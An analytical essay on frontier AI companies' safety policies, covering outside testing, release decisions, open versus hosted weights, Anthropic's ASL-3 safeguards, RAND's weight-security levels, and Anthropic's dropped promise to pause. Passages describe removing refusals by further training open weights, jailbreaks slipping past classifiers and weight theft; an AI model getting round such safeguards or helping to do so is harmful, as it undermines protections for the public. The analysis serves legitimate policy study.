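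Published commitments are vague about how much access and time outside evaluators should get. In its guidance for frontier models, the Partnership on AI says developers should give them "sufficient model access, computational resources, and time" before release, but does not define "sufficient". Anthropic's current policy calls for tests by external parties "as appropriate". When the company submits a risk report to outside reviewers, it gives them a nearly unredacted copy and asks for their public comments within 30 days, but the policy sets no minimum period for outsiders who test the model itself. A fixed period, such as four weeks with an unfiltered version, would be easy to specify and check, though it could delay a release by the same amount of time.

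### The decision to release

The companies then decide whether the results are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can recommend more safeguards, but the chief executive or someone they name makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough to release.

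These processes make it harder to release a dangerous model by accident, but they do less to stop a chief executive who knows the risk and wants to release it anyway.

Cyber abilities complicate the decision, because a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software could help a criminal break in or help the hospital fix them first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says companies must weigh the benefits to defenders as well as the harm. One compromise is a phased release, in which a company first offers the model to a small group it trusts. Microsoft lists this among its safeguards for models with new or advanced abilities. A phased release could give defenders a head start, but only against attackers who have no similar model.

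### One model, released in two ways

So far the company has planned to host its model, keeping the weights on its own computers and letting customers send in requests, but it could publish the weights instead. The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* gives different advice for each choice. (A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses.) According to the Partnership on AI (2023), experts from Meta, Microsoft and other organisations helped develop the guidance.

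A developer first classifies its model as specialised (built for a narrow purpose), advanced (such as an ordinary chatbot) or frontier (well beyond the current state of the art). It then chooses whether to release the weights openly, host the model for users, keep development closed, or make a limited release for research. Each combination of model and release type has a list of baseline practices, which are the suggested minimum, and recommended practices that go further.

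A chatbot that handles text and images and is about as capable as its competitors falls in the middle category. For both kinds of release, the company should run its own tests, give outside researchers controlled access, commission red-teaming, publish the results and set up a way to report incidents. The recommended steps for the two kinds differ most after release.

| Step | Hosted service | Open weights |
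| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Internal and external tests, including red-teaming | The same, plus attempts to undo the safety features, for example by further training |
| Limits on use | Terms of use, checks on identity or eligibility, limits on the rate of requests, content filters | A licence that bans harmful uses, and built-in safety features that users cannot easily remove |
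| Monitoring | Continuous monitoring for misuse and other harm | Public feedback in forums and code repositories |
| If something goes wrong | Restrict, suspend or retire the model | Stop hosting it or change the licence |

If a company hosts a chatbot that helps people write convincing extortion letters, it can quickly add a filter and close the accounts involved. A company that has published the model's weights can change the licence, but extortionists are unlikely to comply with it. The guidance acknowledges that a developer in effect cannot shut down systems that others have built on open weights.

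The open list therefore depends heavily on safety features that users cannot easily remove, and developers have no reliable way to build those. A user who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, since the model then has less to reveal, and Amazon lists a version of this among its safeguards. But a determined user might train the missing knowledge back in, and some of it is also useful for medicine or computer security.

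A chatbot that can send emails and run programs for its users could count as a frontier model. One criterion is whether the provider lets the model execute commands or act directly in the world, and a model need not meet every criterion. For hosted frontier models, the guidance recommends additional precautions: the company should begin with smaller versions, forecast the model's abilities before training, publish its testing plans in advance and try the model in limited settings first. For open frontier models, the guidance has no list of practices and only advises developers to begin with staged releases and restricted access until they have shown that their safeguards are adequate.

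The Partnership wrote those categories in 2023, when few chatbots could act for their users. Most leading products now can. Read literally, the guidance would discourage almost every large developer from publishing the weights of its best model, which the Partnership may not have intended.

A company that publishes a model's weights also passes some responsibility to others. In November 2024 the Partnership on AI added guidance for companies that adapt, host or build applications with another developer's model. This fills a gap because a hosting service can remove a harmful model or block an abusive customer after the original developer has lost control. The guidance has no effect on people who run the model on their own machines.

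### ASL-3, a promised standard in use

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make a weapon. Anthropic, one of these companies, had promised in its policy to apply a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to models that might give such help, and it applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

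The old policy specified the result Anthropic had to achieve but not the method. Red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. The company also had to find and fix successful attacks quickly, and decide in advance what evidence would show the system was working as intended. To meet the standard, Anthropic combined several kinds of protection, which are still the minimum under its current policy.

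One safeguard is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads a user's request or the main model's answer and estimates how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. If the estimate is high enough, the system blocks the exchange. An output classifier can catch an attack even when the user has successfully disguised the request, because the answer must still contain the dangerous information in some form.

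Because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose 10 out of 10 million requests are real attempts to make a weapon. A classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 harmless requests will stop about 10 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones will come from students, doctors and vaccine researchers, who have the most reason to ask about pathogens.

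Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the classifiers. Its old policy called for vetting these users, controlling their access, keeping logs and having a plan for incidents. The exemption makes the service more useful to a vaccine laboratory, but it also gives criminals more reason to steal the laboratory's passwords.

Bug bounties pay outsiders who find a jailbreak and report it privately. They attract many kinds of attacker cheaply, and the company pays only for results. They can't show that no jailbreak remains, and someone who wants to use a jailbreak has little reason to sell it. Anthropic's current policy includes a plan for its own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. The company has tied that plan to its threshold for automated research.

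Account monitoring can catch misuse that the other measures miss. A single question about fermentation equipment looks innocent, but forty questions from one account over a week, each about a different step, may look suspicious. Staff or software can look for such patterns, and the company can then close accounts and, if necessary, go to the police. This requires keeping records of what users ask, so better monitoring leaves them with somewhat less privacy.

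Companies use several layers of safeguards because each one fails sometimes. If three layers each missed 1 attack in 10, and their failures were unrelated, only 1 attack in 1,000 would get through all three. In practice the failures are related, since an attacker who writes a request in code may fool both the model and the classifier. The true figure would lie between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, and companies can find it only by testing.

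Anthropic delivered the protections it had promised, which makes ASL-3 one of the better examples of an if-then commitment at work. But on 14 May 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, it changed the standard so that its security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This reasoning does not account for an employee posting stolen weights online, which would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

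The minimum standard in Anthropic's current policy is hard for an outsider to check. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as their first version, so a tester would need access to both versions to compare them. It says it will report changes in its risk reports, and that it can't guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting.

### Five levels of protection against theft

All these safeguards fail if someone steals the weights, so a company that puts strong filters on a hosted model also needs strong security. Weights are easy to copy. Developers still sometimes keep them on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI on protecting data centres and model weights.

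*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, is the most widely used guide to protecting model weights. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware, and estimates which attackers could use each. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

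| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs who try well-known tricks |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised crime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The same agencies when the weights are a top priority |

Levels 4 and 5 differ in how much priority a state gives to stealing the weights. A state agency that attacks hundreds of companies a year will often move on from a difficult one. But if its government is determined to get a particular model, the agency can spend years on the attack, recruit company employees and use techniques that aren't publicly known.

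Some defences at the higher levels rely more on physical limits than on software. Microsoft says its most dangerous models would probably need a physical limit on how fast data can leave the network that holds them. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the connection carries at most one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to send them out, even using the whole connection, which would give the company a good chance of noticing. The limit would also force the company to do most of its work with the model inside that network, which would slow its researchers down.

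### What companies promise to stop

Google DeepMind's framework ties its thresholds to RAND's security levels. It recommends level 2 for models that cross its thresholds for weapons, cyberattack or manipulation, and level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research. So for a model that could help people make biological weapons, the framework recommends enough security to stop opportunistic hackers, but not necessarily an organised crime group. Google's actual security may be much better, but the framework does not commit the company to it.

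Most other companies describe attackers in their own words. xAI says its security is sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor", and Microsoft promises protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders for models it rates as high-risk. Both are close to level 3. ASL-3 is also near level 3, covering criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and states that attack indiscriminately, but it excludes sophisticated insiders. G42's highest level is meant to withstand concerted, state-supported attempts. For its most dangerous models, Meta promises whatever is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which could let it reject almost any measure on commercial grounds.

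No company in METR's comparison promises level 5. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has argued that reaching it is not currently possible. Some of what it requires, such as purpose-built data centres and special hardware, takes years to plan and build. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND report, proposes a national programme to reach that level, which suggests that he does not expect companies to manage it by themselves.

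Even if a company protected its weights perfectly, a rival that learned how it trained its model could train a similar one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and points out that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. Limits on network traffic would not stop knowledge from leaking in this way.

### Why Anthropic recommends level 4 without promising it

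Anthropic's earlier policy included a future standard equivalent to level 4. Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* how the company moved level 4 into a list of recommendations for the whole industry in February 2026. Anthropic still promises to keep ASL-3. It recommends roughly level 4 for models that can replace rare weapons experts or meet its threshold for automated research.

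Anthropic's main argument is that one developer can't make the world safe alone. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and a state wants to steal one. If Anthropic reaches level 4 and the others stay at level 3, the state will probably steal from one of the others. Anthropic will have spent a great deal of money and slowed its research, and the state will still have an equally dangerous model. If all three reach level 4, the state may be unable to steal any of the models.

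This argument is strong only when the companies' models are equally capable. If Anthropic's model is a year ahead, a thief can't get an equivalent elsewhere, so whether the thief gets one depends mostly on Anthropic's own security. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it promises to require a much stronger case for safety if it has a clear lead. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, and companies rarely know that about each other.

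Google DeepMind took a similar position before Anthropic. Its framework recommends security level 4 for a model that can automate a research team's work, and adds that the whole field must adopt this level. If each company waits for the other to act first, both could delay for a long time. Anthropic says it will promote the recommendations through policy work and by setting an example, but it will be hard for the company to set an example for level 4 while its own security is at level 3.

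Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, were at first rather negative about Anthropic's new policy but later became more positive. They thought an honest statement of what the company would do was better than a promise it would not keep, and they noted that it had not lowered any of its existing protections. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own plans. For level 4, the new policy is more honest, but the old promise had some value because it gave Anthropic's security staff a public commitment to cite when they asked for money.

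### Do companies promise only what pays?

A cynical explanation for much of this pattern is that companies adopt the measures that help their business and neglect those that only cost money. Filters prevent bad publicity, account monitoring catches fraud as well as terrorism, and bug bounties are cheap. Model weights are very valuable, so any company would want to guard them. xAI's framework also includes protection against rivals who copy a model by training on its reasoning, a measure that is hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial self-defence.

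METR's comparison partly supports this view. All twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models, and eleven include security for model weights. Only nine specify when the company will test, and only seven commit it to a serious effort to elicit a model's full capabilities, which costs money and can only produce results the company would rather not see. Outside testers have no guaranteed period for their work.

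The companies' promises stop at about security level 3, which is consistent with commercial self-interest. Level 3 protects against criminal gangs and corporate spies, who could sell a company's weights to a competitor, so stopping them also protects its profits. Level 4 protects against foreign intelligence agencies. If one quietly copied the weights for military use, the company might not lose any customers, so most of the benefit of level 4 goes to everyone else. But level 4 is also far more difficult to reach, so a company that cared only about safety might have stopped at level 3 too.

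Other evidence counts against the cynical view that companies adopt safeguards only out of commercial self-interest. ASL-3 classifiers use computing power on every request they check and block some paying customers, including scientists with legitimate requests. If Anthropic cared only about revenue, it could have used a looser filter and relied on the model's refusals. Its exclusion of sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers is also odd on this view, because a business should fear employees who might take secrets to a competitor. Researchers who scored companies on their public disclosures gave them an average of only 17% for weight security, the safeguard that ought to serve their interests best. That score may reflect secrecy more than neglect, since companies have good reasons not to disclose their security measures.

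Companies are much more willing to accept a predictable expense for safety than a constraint on when they can release a model. Classifiers add a known amount to the cost of each answer. Reserving a month for outside testers, or having to reach a higher level of security first, could delay a product while a competitor's goes on sale.

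## Promises to pause development and how they were weakened

A promise to pause constrains a company's schedule more than any other commitment. If a model reaches a threshold before the promised protections are ready, the company stops training it, or keeps it off the market, until they are. Because a late safeguard can delay a product, even an executive who cares only about revenue has a reason to fund safety work early.

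How long a company must pause depends on how early it learns that its models are nearing the threshold. Suppose it needs six months to raise its security to the promised standard. If tests show in March that a new model has crossed the threshold, the company must pause until September. If it had known the previous September that the threshold was near, it could have finished the work by March and avoided the pause. This is why Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer in its tests.

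The effect of a pause also depends on what the company stops. Keeping a model off the market does not remove the risks from internal use and theft. If the company also stops training, it avoids creating an even more dangerous model, but its chips and researchers may sit idle while rivals keep working.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged that the remaining risk stayed below their thresholds. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk that low. Each company set its own thresholds and judged its own risk, so the promise was easier to keep than it sounds. But it contained no exception for a company whose rivals did not stop.

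### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

Anthropic had made a similar promise eight months before Seoul. As Williams and Freund recount, the company described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A footnote to the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

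In October 2024 Anthropic made this exception much wider. It could now lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. For example, if a rival was about to release an unfiltered model that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon, Anthropic would no longer need reason to expect an imminent global catastrophe, as it did under the 2023 exception, before loosening its own rules. In return, it promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

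The idea of an exception was older than Anthropic's policy. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop this kind of policy, before he joined Anthropic. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) quotes METR's original advice that a company might continue development if it had exhausted other ways to prevent the risk from its rivals. The company should then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe.

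The table lists the changes that affected when Anthropic would pause or who could question a decision to continue. It draws on Anthropic's published version histories and on Williams and Freund's account.

| Version | Date | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widens the exception. A model that can copy itself and adapt now leads to more tests, not automatically to stronger protections |
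| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause and adds three commitments that depend on rivals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets an independent trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
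| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the automated-research threshold, which determines when two of the commitments that depend on rivals apply |

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy removed a possible reason to stop development. Under the earlier rule, Anthropic could not build a model at one safety level until it had worked out how to recognise the next. It dropped the rule less than two months before it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That view of the science is reasonable, but the new promise does not require Anthropic to delay training a model.

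### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 no longer committed Anthropic to pause when it could not keep risk acceptable. It also no longer specified protections two safety levels ahead. The company kept its existing protections, the officer responsible for the policy and a channel for staff to report breaches. It added regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and model alignment.

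Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its progress openly. It may change the goals, but says it will try not to lower one simply because it can't reach it. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of them by launching several ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how different rules for keeping user data could improve its safeguards. Both are useful, but launching research projects doesn't require a company to slow the development of its models.

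Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping the promise. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had appeared before the trial ended. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company had hoped, and one company might find it impossible to provide the strongest protections alone.

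According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought in February 2026 that there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He writes that people generally understood the old policy to require the company, once it reached them, to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time unless the company paused, "potentially for years", or restricted its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

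Karnofsky also argues that the promise distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He says he felt the pressure but doesn't think it led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

His account is credible because it embarrasses the company, and a later event is consistent with it. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, although its evidence from current models was ambiguous. By then the declaration no longer required it to pause. The same problem could instead have been a reason to keep the pause requirement and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic would have needed to find an organisation able to do this, and its leaders would still have opposed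 pausing unilaterally.

Anthropic also considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this because it would have undermined the purpose of the policy. A company that did this could have left its promise to pause in place for years without any risk of having to act on it, and outsiders might have noticed only if they read the definitions closely.

Williams and Freund point out that the old policy was already conditional in principle, because of the exception for rivals. The biggest change was to the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong protections, which it might lower if its rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. The old policy required the company to pause in that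 case, whereas the new one allows it to continue.

### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the current policy describes three situations in which Anthropic would respond to its rivals' actions. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model has crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Would it delay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
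| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
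| It has strong evidence that a rival uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

No row in the table requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. That may be the most dangerous situation, and it is the one Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy.

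The first commitment also lasts only as long as the company's lead. If Anthropic is five months ahead and needs a year to contain the risk, it will stop for about five months and may then continue with seven months of the work undone. Researchers could use the delay to find problems, but the commitment is much weaker than a promise to wait until the model is safe.

The second commitment doesn't apply if even one rival with highly capable models is unable to make a strong argument for safety. Suppose Anthropic has four such rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make that argument. The chance that all four can is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival, and it acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

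It is unclear whether the November declaration brought the first two commitments into effect. They apply to models, and the declaration was about a trend, but the first also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so they may now be relevant. Even if they are, Anthropic probably could not have the evidence about its rivals that either commitment requires, because OpenAI, Google and Meta are all building frontier models.

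Since April, the appendix has said that these commitments don't prevent Anthropic from taking other precautions. In the current version, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This adds no obligation, since Anthropic could already pause whenever it chose, but employees could quote it when arguing with their managers. Karnofsky describes the commitments about rivals as a way to signal Anthropic's intentions, and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small.

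### What other companies promised

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version instead required adequate safeguards before release for models with High abilities, and also during development for models with Critical abilities. OpenAI said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what those safeguards should be. When it rated Astra as Critical for cyberattack in September 2026, the 2025 version therefore allowed further development only if OpenAI had already specified them.

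The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's.

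The duty to announce the change is valuable because it prevents OpenAI from relaxing its rules quietly. The requirement to have stronger safeguards than the rival still allows weak ones. If the rival's filters stop 10% of attempts to get help with a weapon, OpenAI could meet the requirement with filters that stop 20%. The condition about overall risk could rule out such weak filters, but OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

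Google DeepMind said in its first framework, in May 2024, that if a model reached the warning level in its tests before protections were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or add other measures to keep the model from crossing a threshold unprotected. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar measures. Unlike OpenAI, it neither specified what a rival would have to do nor promised to announce that it was relying on this condition. An outsider therefore couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had broken its commitment or decided that the condition no longer held.

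In February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome if it could not reduce the risk. It also promised not to release somewhat less capable models until it had made them safer. The word "uniquely" already makes an exception for cases where a rival's model would enable the same outcome, so Meta did not need a separate one.

Some companies made simpler promises. In its 2025 framework, Microsoft said it would pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Amazon promised only to delay deploying a model until suitable safeguards were in place, which would let the company continue training it. G42 said it would restrict deployment if its safeguards fell short and pause development if its security did.

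### Marginal risk as a reason to go ahead

Most of the exceptions for rivals rest on an argument about marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to the risk from models that others already offer. The argument is much stronger for some dangers than for others.

Suppose five companies offer equally capable models with no filters, and a terrorist needs only one of them. The chance of a successful attack this year is 5% if at least one of these models is available and zero otherwise. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist will use another and the chance will still be 5%, so each company can correctly say that its own marginal risk is zero. The five estimates add up to zero, even though withdrawing all five models would eliminate a 5% risk.

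Now suppose the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, and that each of the five companies has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this way. The total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If one company stops, the total falls to about 3.9%. In this case, a rival's recklessness does not justify continuing, because each additional model adds to the total risk. A company that used marginal risk to justify continuing would have to show that its presence made the others safer.

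If Anthropic concludes that the industry's models pose a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by its own small contribution to that risk, it must compare its models and protections with those of its rivals, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what others have already done. These conditions don't stop the company from going ahead, but they would make it difficult to do so without putting the reasons in writing.

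### Two companies in a race

Anthropic describes the underlying difficulty as a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. A game between two companies, A and B, illustrates this. Each company has a model that has crossed a dangerous threshold, and must decide whether to pause or continue development. The payoffs below are invented and combine everything a company cares about, including profit and safety. Higher numbers are better, and Company A's payoff comes first.

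| | B pauses | B continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| A continues | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 3 by continuing. If B pauses, A gets 8 by pausing and 10 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 3 each, though each would get 8 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

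An unconditional promise hurts the company that keeps it. If A promises to pause no matter what, B still gets more by continuing, and A gets 0. That payoff is below 3 on the assumption that pausing alone is worse for safety as well as for profit. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones will lose their ability to do useful safety research.

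Suppose instead that A promises to pause only while an inspector confirms that B has paused too. If the inspector is reliable and quick, B can no longer get 10 by continuing alone, because A will resume work. B now gets 8 if it pauses and 3 if it continues, so it pauses. A risks nothing by promising, since the worst it can get is 3, the same as if neither had promised anything.

Even an imperfect inspector can deter B from cheating. If B secretly continues and the inspector catches it in time with probability *p*, B's expected payoff is 3*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 7*p*. This is less than the 8 B gets by pausing honestly if *p* is greater than 2/7, or about 29%. With these payoffs, an inspector who catches half of all cheating in time lowers B's expected payoff from cheating to 6.5, so B prefers to pause. But A is still harmed if B misjudges its chances, cheats and is not caught in time.

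### Which assumptions matter

The result depends on A getting less from pausing alone than from a race. If the payoff for pausing alone were 4 instead of 0, A should pause even if B continued. This could be true if B relied on copying A's advances, so that progress slowed when A stopped, or if the pause persuaded governments to act. Williams and Freund think that a pause would have credibly signaled serious risk and might have prompted action on the collective problem. Karnofsky expects that in the present political climate it would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. No frontier company has publicly paused for long enough to provide direct evidence either way. Karnofsky thinks that a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he does not think anyone can reliably specify them in advance.

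The assumption that Anthropic's presence makes the race safer also weakens as Anthropic moves faster. A careful company can do more safety research and set a better example. But if it releases models as fast as its least careful rival, with similar protections, the difference between 0 and 3 mostly measures its profits.

B's preferences matter just as much. In the table, B would rather both companies pause than both race. A company that is behind, or that thinks the danger is exaggerated, may prefer that both race. If a joint pause were worth only 2 to B, B would choose the race, which is worth 3, and A's conditional promise would have no effect even with a perfect inspector. The government could change B's decision with a penalty for continuing that reduced the race's value to B by more than 1.

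Karnofsky thinks the real situation is closer to this second version. He says the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, or a coordination problem at all, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a unilateral pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". His position is awkward because he led the rewrite, and Anthropic's official reason for it was a collective action problem. If he is right, the promises to match careful rivals will rarely apply, and the case for a law is stronger than the new policy suggests.

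Finally, an inspector must be able to tell whether a company has paused. A large training run uses so much electricity and so many chips that it is hard to hide from someone inside the company. It is harder to tell whether the chips are training a more dangerous model or serving customers, and researchers working on better training methods may need few chips for most of the day. Karnofsky notes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know how well its rivals protect their models, or how capable their unreleased models are. He therefore opposes promising that Anthropic will pause whenever it lacks evidence about its rivals' conduct, because that could force a costly pause that nobody considered a good idea.

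### People who relied on the promise

Anthropic may have been right to drop the promise and still have wronged people who relied on it. Some employees may have joined the company, or turned down other jobs, because they believed it would stop development if its models became too dangerous. Customers may have chosen it because it seemed more cautious than other suppliers. The promise also gave the public and politicians a reason to worry less about the company. None of these people agreed to the change, and employees cannot get back the years they spent helping to build the models.

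Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and failed to correct people who took it that way. Karnofsky largely accepts this. He says it was easy to get the impression that the company was committing to pause unilaterally, "and Anthropic is responsible for that". But he emphasises that the company always had the right to revise the policy, and that its exceptions for rivals were public. He wants people to judge whether each revision is an improvement, without assuming that loosening a commitment is dishonourable.

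That standard would suit an internal plan better than a public promise. People rely on a promise because the company might later see good reasons to do something else. If the company will stop only when stopping still seems best at the time, outsiders learn little more from the promise than they would by asking the company what it intends to do.

Karnofsky replies that changing the policy was far from easy. He first pushed for the new approach in February 2025, and Anthropic adopted it a year later. A year of internal argument could stop an executive from abandoning a safeguard to meet a launch date. But it did not protect people outside the company, who relied on the old promise throughout that year while Karnofsky, who was advising on the policy, tried to replace it. Anthropic could have reduced the harm by announcing early that the promise was under review.

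Karnofsky also considered keeping the old promise until Anthropic had to invoke its exception, and he admits that this would not obviously have been wrong. But he feared that staff would have to work from two incompatible plans, and that other companies would conclude they could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient, without anyone reacting. Williams and Freund also prefer the open revision. They think relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

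Even so, they think Anthropic could have promised more without depending on its rivals. For example, it could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for its roadmap goals, or required board approval for any model above a certain level of ability. Neither promise would have forced it to pause development on its own. They also argue that a company that believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has. One reader who responded to Karnofsky's post had expected the commitments to weaken, and was more disappointed that Karnofsky seemed to treat the lack of regulation as someone else's responsibility.

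That criticism is fair as far as it concerns the company's priorities. Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and Anthropic says it will continue to argue for government action. But Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause took effect immediately, while the regulation meant to replace that promise depended on a political climate that Anthropic described as hostile.

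### The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, seven months after the rewrite, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, had left the industry days earlier. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (The Times of Israel) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that companies must pace their progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that development should slow down.

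According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Leading companies would agree on these with help from the United States and other democratic governments. He did not revive the old promise to stop alone. He also wanted agreements with authoritarian governments, and ranked the options by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on models that can develop better versions of themselves would be hardest.

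Limiting the speed of AI development would restrict each company less than a pause would. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. Those treaties are an encouraging precedent because the rivals who signed them distrusted each other. But improvements to an AI model are harder to measure than missile silos, which inspectors and satellites can count.

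In the firmest commitment that ABC News reported, Anthropic said it would immediately give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, whether or not its rivals did the same. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Evaluators with this access might be able to tell whether a company had slowed down. However, the companies did not say how much they would slow down, so the evaluators would have no agreed limit to check.

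The executives' statements are also poor evidence of how they would act. In the game, a company that wanted a joint pause would say it was willing to slow down if others did, but so would a company that wanted to continue while its rivals paused, because it loses nothing by saying so. OpenAI's decision to put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work is somewhat better evidence, since the delay could be costly. But the decision delays raising money rather than training models, and the company could have had other reasons for it.

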